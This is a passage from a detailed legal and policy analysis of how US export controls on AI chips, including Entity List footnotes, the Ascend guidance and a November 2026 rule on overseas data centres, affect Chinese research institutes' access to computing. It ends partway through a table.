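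BAAI then redesigns the chip for 28 nanometres, an older process with flat transistors. The foundry presumption does not apply. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28-nanometre chip from 2015, gives an idea of the possible speed. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or

TPP = 92 × 8 = 736.

This is below the lowest countrywide threshold, 1,600, so the advanced computing rule does not apply either. The chip is still subject to the EAR under the footnote 4 rule, because the customer is BAAI and the factory uses American equipment. BAAI's entry therefore requires a licence for it, and the application faces a presumption of denial. The foundry could make and deliver the same chip to an unlisted institute or Peng Cheng without a US licence, provided the chip contained little US content and was not for a supercomputer.

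Footnote 4 therefore decides the outcome for the 28-nanometre chip, but BAAI does not lose much. Matching the peak performance of one H200 would take more than 21 such chips, and the links between them would reduce their combined performance. The chip could still be useful for research on processor design or for running small models.

BAAI could instead go to SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China, which also offers a 28-nanometre process. This may not help legally, because the footnote 4 rule covers goods made anywhere outside the United States and SMIC's factories contain American machines. SMIC's delivery to BAAI would be an in-country transfer that needs a licence. In practice, however, SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since 2020, has much less to fear from the US government than TSMC does.

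Taiwan may soon enforce similar restrictions itself. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align local export controls with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington. If Taiwan copies the US rule exactly, Peng Cheng's 28-nanometre order will remain possible. Taiwan could instead restrict exports to every organisation on the US list, whether or not their entries carry a footnote.

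### The guidance on Ascend chips

The direct product rules also affect chips that institutes buy from Chinese companies. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who uses certain Chinese accelerators risks breaking US law. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The guidance applies to any chip above the countrywide thresholds from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chip is made.

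BIS argues that such chips are probably subject to the EAR because their makers probably used American design software, machines that depend on US technology, or both. It also argues that somebody probably broke the rules in producing them. The designer needed a licence to send the files to the factory, and the factory needed one to deliver the chips. The rules could require another licence if a company with a footnote 1 or footnote 4 designation was involved. If nobody obtained these licences, anyone who knowingly deals in or uses the chips breaches General Prohibition Ten.

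BIS presumes the violation without proving it for each chip. It recommends that buyers ask the supplier to confirm that the licences exist, but Huawei is unlikely to have them. BIS exempts people who obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart, so research companies can still study the 910C.

The examples do not include the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made before Huawei lost access in 2020. The argument about illegal production does not apply to chips from that period.

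BIS addressed the warning to companies "in the United States and abroad". Its first press release stated that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but BIS soon removed the worldwide reference. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the US measures could be breaking Chinese law. A multinational with a data centre in Shanghai could therefore face penalties from either government.

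The guidance makes it harder to plead ignorance under an existing prohibition, but does not create a new one. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. These are serious threats to an American company, an engineer with US citizenship, or a cloud provider in Malaysia that also buys Nvidia chips, but they matter much less to a Chinese institute with no property in the United States. BIS usually sanctions a foreign organisation by putting it on the Entity List, and BAAI and Peng Cheng are already on it. An unlisted institute has more to lose, at least in principle, but listing every Ascend user would mean listing a large part of China's technology industry.

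The guidance could still cut off the institutes' Ascend clusters from foreign help. A European software company that maintained a cluster of 910Cs at Peng Cheng would be "servicing" the chips under General Prohibition Ten, and so would risk violating it. The company would run the same risk at an unlisted university, because the presumed violation lies in how Huawei had the chips made.

### Direct and indirect effects on the institutes

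The footnote directly affects 11 of the 12 institutes and universities in the first section's table, all but Peng Cheng. It complicates the purchase of ordinary foreign electronics for all 11, but far fewer would ever send a chip design to a foundry. The supercomputing centres, for example, mainly operate machines that others build. The clearest candidates are BAAI, which BIS accuses of having developed advanced computing chips; the Institute of Computing Technology, which has designed processors for decades; and NUDT, which designed the accelerators for an upgrade of its TianHe-2 supercomputer.

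The direct product rules affect all 12 mainly through their accelerator suppliers. Huawei has a footnote 1 designation, and Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and Sophgo have footnote 4 designations. None of them can lawfully have a competitive accelerator made by TSMC or Samsung without a US licence, so they depend on Chinese foundries with older equipment. BIS has restricted those foundries too. In December 2024 it added direct product rules for foreign chipmaking machines and controls on high-bandwidth memory, which nearly every large accelerator needs.

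These restrictions reduce the supply and quality of Chinese accelerators for every buyer, whether or not it is on the Entity List. When Peng Cheng and an unlisted laboratory in Shanghai each order Ascend 910Cs, they get the same chip from the same limited production. Removing Peng Cheng from the list would not give it a better Ascend chip, because Huawei would first need a licence for its own manufacturing or a Chinese foundry that could match TSMC.

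## Renting chips in data centres outside China

An institute in Beijing can train a model on accelerators in Malaysia or Virginia without any chip entering China. It sends its data and programs over a network and downloads the finished model. Until November 2026, US export law hardly restricted this, even for organisations on the Entity List, so BAAI could legally rent Nvidia chips that nobody could legally sell to it. BIS then began requiring a licence for data centres to provide large amounts of computing to customers headquartered in China, whether or not those customers are on the Entity List.

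### Why renting was outside the rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and technology. In an advisory opinion of 13 January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that providing computing capacity, such as letting customers store data or run programs on remote computers, is a service and is not itself subject to the EAR. BIS took the same position in November 2014, when it answered a similar question about customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it.

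The opinions do not allow a provider to export controlled software or technology along with the service, as DeButts (2014), a lawyer, pointed out at the time. Separate rules restrict what Americans may do to support certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence users, even if no export is involved.

BAAI's Entity List entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", but computing time is not such an item. The chips are subject to the EAR, but their supplier delivers them to the data centre, which usually isn't listed. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls therefore did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where the same hardware would have needed a licence.

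BIS wrote the first opinion when cloud computing mostly meant storage and business software. It kept that position after October 2022, when the hardware Chinese customers could rent became much better than the hardware they could import.

### Who has rented

The best evidence about institutes comes from Chinese tender documents. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported in Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* that state-linked organisations were using Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other clouds to access advanced American chips and AI models. They found at least 11 that had sought such access in the previous year. Four of them named AWS, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries, according to Verdict's *Chinese entities use cloud services to access restricted US AI chips*.

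Shenzhen University paid an intermediary called Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 servers. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model called GeoGPT, announced in April 2024 that it planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS, according to StratNews Global's *Chinese Firms Access US Chips and AI via Amazon Cloud*. The laboratory told Reuters that it did not go through with the purchase. XM's *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* also includes a vocational college in Fujian that spent 85,000 yuan on AWS.

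These contracts were small. AWS charged roughly $12 per H100-hour in 2024. At that price, Shenzhen University's money would have paid for 2,300 chip-hours, or twelve days on one server with eight chips. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section would take more than 250 contracts of that size.

Shenzhen University and Zhejiang Lab do not appear to have been on the Entity List. The clearest example of a listed institution in the Reuters review is the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), whose research institute in Suzhou wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips could train the example model in about 19 days at an MFU of 40 per cent. But a company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, and BIS did not list the university until May. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider, so the servers may have been in China. The contract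 is evidence that a research institute sought computing on this scale, but not that a listed one obtained it abroad.

Similarly, iFlytek, a company BIS listed in 2019, rented access to A100s through cloud providers, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Those servers may also have been in China.

The largest known rentals abroad involve companies not known to be on the Entity List. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan stresses that such arrangements were neither secret nor illegal.

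He also argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This underrates them. If they were B200s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second, then at 40 per cent MFU they delivered

2,300 × (2,250 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

enough to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 18 days. Tan's point holds better for the largest models of 2026, which take far more computing than V3 did.

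The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for restricted entities. That was true legally, but the public record contains no overseas rental by a listed research institute comparable to Tencent's or INF Tech's.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. These identity checks might have revealed that Shenzhen University was behind Yunda Technology, but they would not by themselves have barred the university or even a customer on the Entity List. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

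BIS took a different approach on 13 May 2025, the day it published its guidance on Ascend chips, by warning that supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre may need a licence. This applied if the supplier knew that the data centre would use the chips to train models for companies based in China, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same could apply to a data centre that already had the chips and began to use them in this way. The warning was narrow because a supplier would have had to know what a model was for, which even the data centre might not know during training.

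Congress has considered changing the definition of an export instead. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to computing as it controls chip exports. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and a revised one in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version. The Act was still a bill when Tan wrote in May 2026. BIS did not need it for the rule it issued in November, because that rule controls the supply of chips to data centres and does not treat remote access as an export.

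### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to customers from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A customer's nationality depends on where it and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese.

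The EAR's usual knowledge standard applies, so suppliers can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The control covers indirect access, including by institutes that rent through intermediaries. If a reseller like Yunda Technology rents servers for a university in Shenzhen, the data centre should count the university's computing as Chinese even if the reseller is headquartered in Singapore.

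The requirement can also arise long after delivery. A data centre in Thailand might buy its chips for Thai banks and later rent most of them to Chinese companies. That change of use is an in-country transfer if it takes the Chinese customers over the threshold, and the data centre then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the data centre was not a party to the original export. A supplier also cannot avoid the requirement by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small shares of US content does not apply.

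The rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold simply by dividing its chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption will matter to Alibaba and ByteDance but very little to research institutes. It will also be difficult to police, because the same accelerators can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers'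 workloads.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, with no presumption of denial under section 744.24. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily shut down a cluster in Jakarta, but it can stop the owner from buying the next generation of chips, which is a serious threat to a company whose business is renting out computing.

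The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries, which do not include Japan. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it needs a licence under section 744.24 if it expects to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers there.

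The data centre control covers only chips above the countrywide performance thresholds. Nvidia's H20 is just below them, so a data centre in Japan could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers without a licence under section 744.24. That would suit an institute that mainly wanted to run trained models.

### What fits under the threshold

The number of H200s that takes a data centre over the limit is

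12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

The table gives the largest number of each chip that stays within it.

| Chip | TPP | Largest number within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

Tencent's 15,000 B200s total about 540 million TPP, which is 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's Blackwell chips total about seven times the threshold. The 4,000 A100s that USTC's institute wanted would also exceed it, at about 20 million TPP. The threshold therefore covers every large rental described above but none of the small AWS contracts.

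A cluster just under the limit is still a substantial machine. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 40 per cent MFU, 90 days of training would deliver

(7.5 × 10¹⁷) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about 70 per cent of what DeepSeek-V3's main training run took (3.3 × 10²⁴). The cluster could finish a run of that size in about 127 days, or train the 70-billion-parameter example in 32. DeepSeek's records suggest that the 127-day estimate is only slightly optimistic. They show about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main run on H800s, which do this arithmetic at the same speed as H200s, and 757 chips would take 147 days to provide that many hours.

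BIS justified the rule as preventing access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models. A listed institute can still train one model the size of DeepSeek-V3 every four or five months on a cluster within the limit. The threshold therefore serves its stated purpose only if "advanced" means well beyond DeepSeek-V3, or if the customer needs models sooner. An institute using such a cluster could not keep up with laboratories that use tens of thousands of chips, and it would have little capacity left for experiments during the main training run.

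The limit is still high compared with what listed universities are known to rent inside China. It allows about 26 times the combined computing power of all the chips Northwestern Polytechnical is known to have rented in 2026. At the Chinese market price of about 11 yuan per H200-hour, 90 days on 757 H200s would cost about 18 million yuan, or $2.5 million. Prices abroad may be higher, but an institute of BAAI's size could probably afford several times that amount.

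An institute could also rent from several unconnected operators, staying below the limit at each. Tan warns that customers might spread their training across data centres to hide how much computing they use. Training a single large model this way would be hard, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. Separate clusters would work well for experiments, generating training data or running finished models, which together take up much of a laboratory's computing.

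### One Chinese customer or all of them

All this assumes that the institute has the 12,000,000 TPP to itself, which depends on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. BIS uses both "an entity" and "companies" in its explanation of the rule. Wiley describes the limit as applying to computing power provided to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster writes of computing provided to "companies". Morrison Foerster also advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves customers from China and the other restricted countries from their other computing, which makes most sense if the Chinese customers count together.

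The limit can reasonably be read as applying to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. BIS is worried about training advanced models, which ten universities with 100 H200s each cannot do as easily as a single company with 1,000. This favours separate limits. But a company that wanted 3,000 chips could easily evade separate limits by renting through four front companies in the same building. A combined limit avoids that problem, and a data centre can check it without working out which of its Chinese customers are cooperating.

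The combined reading is safer for a data centre until BIS clarifies the point, but it would make the limit much tighter for institutes. A data centre that already rents 700 H200s to a Chinese technology company would have room for only 57 more. One that serves Tencent on the scale of the Japanese contract would have room for none, and would need a licence before it could use newly delivered chips to serve any Chinese customer. An institute that wanted several hundred chips would have to find an operator with few other Chinese customers.

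The choice between "entity" and "company" could also matter because BAAI is a non-profit and a university is not a company in the ordinary sense. But a data centre would be unwise to assume that the control excludes them. BIS uses "entity" in its main description of the control, and excluding state laboratories would defeat its purpose.

### What listing still adds

Section 744.24 treats BAAI the same as an unlisted institute of the same size, so any disadvantage from being listed must come from the older rules. Any such disadvantage would be clearest when a data centre buys chips for one listed customer.

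If a Japanese cloud company ordered 500 H200s for a cluster that only BAAI would use, Nvidia would not need a licence under the new rule. The order would come to about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold, and Japan is not one of the five countries. But if BAAI chose the hardware, paid for the whole cluster for three years and controlled everything that ran on it, Nvidia would have good reason to regard BAAI as the real end user. Nvidia would then need a licence under the Entity List, and the application would face a presumption of denial.

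An unlisted Beijing institute in the same position would not get the H200s freely either, because the countrywide controls also cover advanced chips for Chinese organisations in other countries. But the ordinary processors, network cards and storage around the chips normally need licences only if they are for BAAI. Peng Cheng Laboratory would fall in between, because its listing lacks footnote 4 and its suppliers would therefore need licences mainly for the American parts.

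Most customers rent a share of a cluster that a cloud company has bought for general use. This makes it much harder to call the institute an end user, for the reasons given in the section on renting inside China, so listing does little to make chips harder to get. Listing can still limit the software that comes with the chips. A cloud company usually needs no licence to let an unlisted institute download a proprietary server-management program, but it needs one to send the same program to BAAI. Published open-source software is not subject to the EAR, so a listed institute can avoid much of the problem by using open-source tools.

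Listing probably matters more when a data centre applies for a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. BIS reviews these applications case by case, so an application to serve an unlisted customer has a real chance of approval. If the customer is listed and counts as a party to the transaction, the presumption of denial in its Entity List entry may apply. Even if it does not count as a party, officials would have reason to hesitate. A cloud company with a valuable contract from Tencent would be foolish to risk its licence for one laboratory. BIS could also approve the application on condition that no listed organisation gets access, as it already does in its H200 licences for China.

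The table compares two institutes that use H200s in a country that is neither China nor one of the five new licence countries. One institute is on the Entity List, with an entry like BAAI's, and the other is not.

| Arrangement | Unlisted institute | Listed institute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a general cloud, under the threshold | No licence for the chips | No licence for the chips, but one for proprietary software it downloads |
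| Cluster bought for the institute alone, under the threshold | Licence for the chips if the institute is the end user | Licence for the chips and nearly all other equipment if the institute is the end user; presumption of denial |
| Any arrangement over the threshold | Licence; case by case under section 744.24 | Licence; possible presumption of denial from its own entry |

Some cloud companies will refuse listed customers even when they could legally serve them, as the chipmaker TSMC did with Phytium. Large American providers screen customers against the Entity List and have a lot to lose from a mistake. Smaller operators in Asia may care less, and an intermediary can keep an institute's name out of the contract.

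### Data centres in the United States

BIS describes the new control as applying to data centres "wherever located", but section 744.24 requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. A sale from Nvidia to an American cloud company in Virginia is none of these. Tan pointed out months before the rule that BIS has few tools for dealing with chips that stay in the United States. The new rule does not appear to change that, so a Chinese institute, listed or not, can apparently still rent more than 12,000,000 TPP from an American data centre without anyone needing a licence for the chips.

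Little is known about how often this happens. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home, and he argues that restricting only rentals abroad would push them to use American data centres. A laboratory that BIS has accused of working for the Chinese military has even more reason to worry about who can see its data. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rentals both in the United States and abroad.

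A listed institute that trains a model in an American data centre may also need a licence to take the model home, although this is less certain. If BAAI trained a model in Virginia and downloaded the weights to Beijing without a licence, the download could arguably be an unlawful export of technology to a listed party. BAAI could avoid the question by publishing the weights for anyone to use, as it has done with many of its models, because published technology is generally outside the EAR. The question would be harder to avoid for a model that BAAI wanted to keep private.

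### Legal objections

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes significant but "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access in the past. Operators with long contracts only have to comply from now on if their earlier business was lawful, but they could face penalties for chips they installed years ago if it was not.

The dispute is over what counts as supplying a chip for someone. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, and writes in the preamble that a licence is already required to export advanced chips "for" organisations headquartered in China. Data centre operators can reply that BIS had told the public since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. They can also ask why BIS needed a new section, and why the House passed a bill, if the old rules already covered remote access.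 BIS's best answer is that its opinions covered the service, not the chips. A company that imported a cluster on behalf of one Chinese customer may have needed a licence for the import, even though it needed none to run the customer's programs afterwards.

The data centres have the stronger argument for shared clouds. BIS's case is stronger when an operator bought a cluster for a particular customer, and strongest if that customer was on the Entity List, because the list has always covered end users who were not the buyer.

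The rule may be harder to interpret because BIS, the agency that must answer questions about it, did not write it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they raise the questions about linked data centres and the threshold.

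### Megaspeed and enforcement

On 23 November 2026, four days after the rule took effect, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, to the Entity List. Megaspeed had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials had suspected it of passing chips on to China.

Listing a cloud company can restrict Chinese institutes' computing more than listing one of the institutes. BAAI can often rent chips without receiving any item subject to the EAR, but Megaspeed cannot run a modern data centre without buying such items. Suppliers now need licences to provide it with new accelerators and replacement parts. However, the listing does not remove the chips already in Megaspeed's data centres or forbid Chinese institutes from renting them. While BIS's affiliates rule remains suspended, the listing also does not cover legally separate subsidiaries that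 BIS has not named.

BIS can use this threat widely. The November rule mentions Entity List designations for foreigners who help to evade it, as well as import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. But BIS has to find the evasion first. Tan notes that the US Government Accountability Office had already found the agency stretched in enforcing its hardware controls. Tan adds that customers can hide behind shell companies and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Much of the checking will therefore fall to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they turn customers away. A listed institute that rents a few hundred chips through a reseller would be among the hardest to find, because it can stay below every threshold and its name may appear only in the reseller's records in China.

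## Chips an institute owned before it was listed

A listed institute can keep using the accelerators it already owns. BAAI did not have to switch off, return or declare any chip it had lawfully acquired before 25 March 2025. But replacement parts and some software now need a licence, which makes the machines harder to maintain. They also fall further behind each year as the leading models take more computing to train.

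### Why a listing does not reach back

Under the EAR, the Entity List's licence requirement applies to exporting an item, reexporting it or transferring it within a country. It does not apply to running a chip that is already installed. The institute can also move servers between its own buildings, or use a working card from one machine to repair another, because the end user stays the same.

However, a change of end use can also count as an in-country transfer, so a listing could affect chips the institute already owned. If BAAI had bought a cluster for medical imaging and later used it for weapons modelling, BIS could argue that this was a new transfer and needed a licence. Switching from one language model to the next is hardly a change of end use.

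The protection does not cover unlawfully exported chips. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to use them knowingly, whether or not BIS has listed the owner. BAAI may therefore keep using an A100 it imported in 2021, but not an H100 that a dealer smuggled in for it in 2024.

In its May 2026 guidance on advanced chips for Chinese-headquartered companies, BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had. This assurance does not remove a licence requirement imposed by an Entity List entry.

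An institute's listing also does not bar it from selling its old machines. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) advises buyers to check whether the goods reached the seller lawfully. BAAI would still need a licence under the countrywide controls to pass its A100s to another Chinese institute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives goods in transit a narrow grace period, which it calls a savings clause. For BAAI, it covered only items that were already aboard a carrier on 25 March 2025 to fill an actual order, and the export, reexport or transfer had to take place by 24 April. The equivalent dates for Peng Cheng Laboratory were 6 January and 5 February 2025.

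Suppose BAAI had ordered 100 ordinary American servers that winter, and that by 25 March, 40 were in Beijing, 30 were on a plane and 30 were still in the supplier's warehouse in California. BAAI could keep the 40 in Beijing and receive the 30 on the plane. The supplier would need a licence to ship the other 30, even if BAAI had already paid for them.

The clause preserved only the terms that applied before the listing, so it did not help institutes get an A100 or H100, which already needed a licence. It could help with Nvidia's H20 only during the 15 days before the countrywide licence requirement of 9 April.

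### Parts and repairs

When an accelerator fails, sending a replacement from abroad is a new export. Unlisted owners have an advantage here because the countrywide controls still allow a few licence exceptions for advanced chips in China, including one for replacement parts, according to *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

If an A100 fails at an unlisted university, an American supplier may be able to replace it without a licence under the conditions in eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*. The equipment must have reached China lawfully. The supplier can send one new part for each broken one, for immediate repair and not to keep as a spare, and the new part may not improve the machine's performance. The old part must be destroyed or returned. The exception covers circuit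 boards with components on them but not "major subsystems", so a single A100 module probably qualifies, while a board carrying eight of them might not.

BAAI's suppliers apparently cannot use this exception. BIS explains in its FAQs that exceptions generally apply to a listed party only if its entry includes them, and BAAI's entry includes none. A supplier would therefore have to apply for a licence to replace even one chip.

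In its *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), BIS told suppliers that Huawei could return goods to them, but that they needed a licence to send the goods back after repair. Huawei's entries, like BAAI's, cover all items subject to the EAR, so the same rule should apply if BAAI sends a broken chip abroad for repair.

As with new equipment, the licence requirement also covers cheap American parts such as power supplies, and Peng Cheng, whose entry lacks footnote 4, can choose from more foreign-made parts than BAAI can.

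Repair labour is easier to get than parts. The EAR does not generally control repair work itself, and General Prohibition Ten applies only if the technician knows of a violation involving the equipment. A European engineer could therefore usually tighten cables and install Chinese replacement fans in BAAI's lawfully imported A100 servers.

Chinese repair shops also weaken the restriction. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen specialised in repairing Nvidia's restricted accelerators, and that one handled up to 500 a month. If a shop repairs BAAI's own chip and returns it, the end user has arguably not changed and there has been no transfer. If the shop fits an American component from its own stock, supplying that component to BAAI would need a licence, but BIS is unlikely to find out.

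When BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, its *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed suppliers with contracts from before the listing to keep maintaining networks and equipment that were already running, including through software updates and patches, for three months. The need for this permission implies that a listing otherwise restricts vendor support. BIS included no such permission when it listed BAAI. Foreign telephone companies depended on Huawei's equipment, but the failure of one of BAAI's servers would affect few people outside China.

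### Firmware, drivers and open-source software

A cluster also needs software, and much of it is free to use and copy. Under eCFR's *Published*, software is generally outside the EAR if its makers have released it to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A listed institute can therefore keep downloading Linux or PyTorch, the program library most researchers use to build their models. But published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets further conditions.

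After Huawei's listing, the Linux Foundation (2019), which hosts many open-source projects, told worried members that they could still collaborate on code, attend meetings and pay membership fees. They could also share security fixes with known users shortly before publishing them, because the EAR treats material about to be published much like published material. The foundation had an interest in keeping Huawei as a member, but its position follows the text of the regulations closely.

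Nvidia's CUDA, the toolkit that programs use to run calculations on its chips, is a harder case. It is free to download, but NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025) prohibits users from distributing it as a stand-alone product, which suggests that it is not "published" as the EAR uses the term. Users must also confirm that US law does not prohibit them from receiving it. A BAAI engineer in Beijing who accepts those terms for a new version may be making a false statement.

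Nvidia's Linux driver, the program that connects the operating system to the chip, is more likely to count as published. Nvidia lets people redistribute it for use with open-source operating systems if they leave the program files unchanged and include the licence. Those conditions are still a restriction, so the driver's status is also uncertain. Nvidia has no duty to support the driver without a separate agreement.

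Firmware, the software built into the hardware, can be harder to replace. If a vendor gives firmware updates or diagnostic programs only to customers with a support contract, supplying them to BAAI is an export and needs a licence. A cluster usually keeps working without the updates, but it may still have security holes or faults that the vendor has already fixed for other customers.

The table compares an unlisted institute and BAAI, assuming that both own A100 servers that reached China lawfully.

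| What the owner needs | Unlisted institute | BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| To keep running its own chips | No licence | No licence |
| An A100 module to replace a broken one | Often a licence exception | Licence; presumption of denial |
| An American power supply or network card | Usually no licence | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Firmware available only to a vendor's customers | Usually no licence, or an exception | Licence; presumption of denial |
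| Published open-source software | Usually outside the EAR | Usually outside the EAR |

In practice, the restriction is weakest for software. An engineer can get a copy of CUDA from a colleague at another institute, and old versions keep working after BIS lists their user. The age of the chips can be a bigger obstacle. CUDA 13, which Nvidia released in 2025, no longer supports the V100, so even an unlisted owner of V100s has to stay on older versions.

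### Evidence of buying ahead

There is good evidence that Chinese companies have stocked up on American chips because they expected Washington to restrict them for the whole country. This only helps if the chips arrive before the restrictions take effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, amid fears of tighter controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, which put the later deliveries in doubt. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia sold less than a third of that amount in the quarter that the April licence requirement cut short.

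The 2022 control on the A100 left less time to prepare. In late August, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, six weeks before BIS published the general rule. By then High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. It had built the cluster for its own research, so the stock may owe more to luck than to foresight.

An institute could also stockpile chips because it expects BIS to list it. This is harder to plan, because BIS gives no warning and the institute must guess the date. But a laboratory with defence ties could have seen the risk after October 2022, when BIS began to describe AI directly as a military tool.

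There is no good public evidence that BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory or the Institute of Computing Technology hurried to buy chips before a listing. The known details of their hardware show only that they used certain chips.

BAAI trained its 2022 vision model EVA on 128 A100s, so it had access to these chips more than two years before its listing, though it may have rented them. It also used an Nvidia cluster for a model it released in 2026, but that doesn't show when the chips were bought.

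Peng Cheng Laboratory's first Cloud Brain used Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. The laboratory built its second around Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2020, so it made its main move away from Nvidia more than four years before BIS listed it. According to MERICS, it now uses Cloud Brain to run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. This record does not suggest that the laboratory was stockpiling American accelerators in late 2024.

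Researchers at the Institute of Computing Technology trained LLaMA-Omni, a 2024 speech model, on four Nvidia L40 GPUs. Nvidia announced the L40 in September 2022, only three months before the institute was listed, so the institute is unlikely to have bought these four before its listing. The researchers may have rented them or used a partner's machine.

A sudden rise in an institute's chip orders before its listing would not necessarily show that it expected to be listed. The Institute of Computing Technology was listed two months after the first countrywide controls, and BAAI was listed two weeks before the H20 restriction. An institute that bought heavily in either period could have been preparing for restrictions that affected every Chinese buyer.

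The lack of evidence also means less for BAAI than for a public university, because BAAI's purchases may be less visible. A tender in late 2024 for several hundred H20s with an unusually short delivery time would be good reason to suspect that an institute was preparing for its own listing.

### How a stock of A100s ages

Suppose an institute has 1,000 A100s, all in working order, and trains on them at an MFU of 40 per cent. In 90 days they deliver

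1,000 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 9.7 × 10²³ operations.

This is slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter example needs. In a full year the same chips deliver about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a little more than the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 used. The next table shows how long the chips would take to train models of different sizes. The figure for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, is based on its 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The figure for xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, is Epoch AI's estimate.

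| Model | Operations | Time on 1,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
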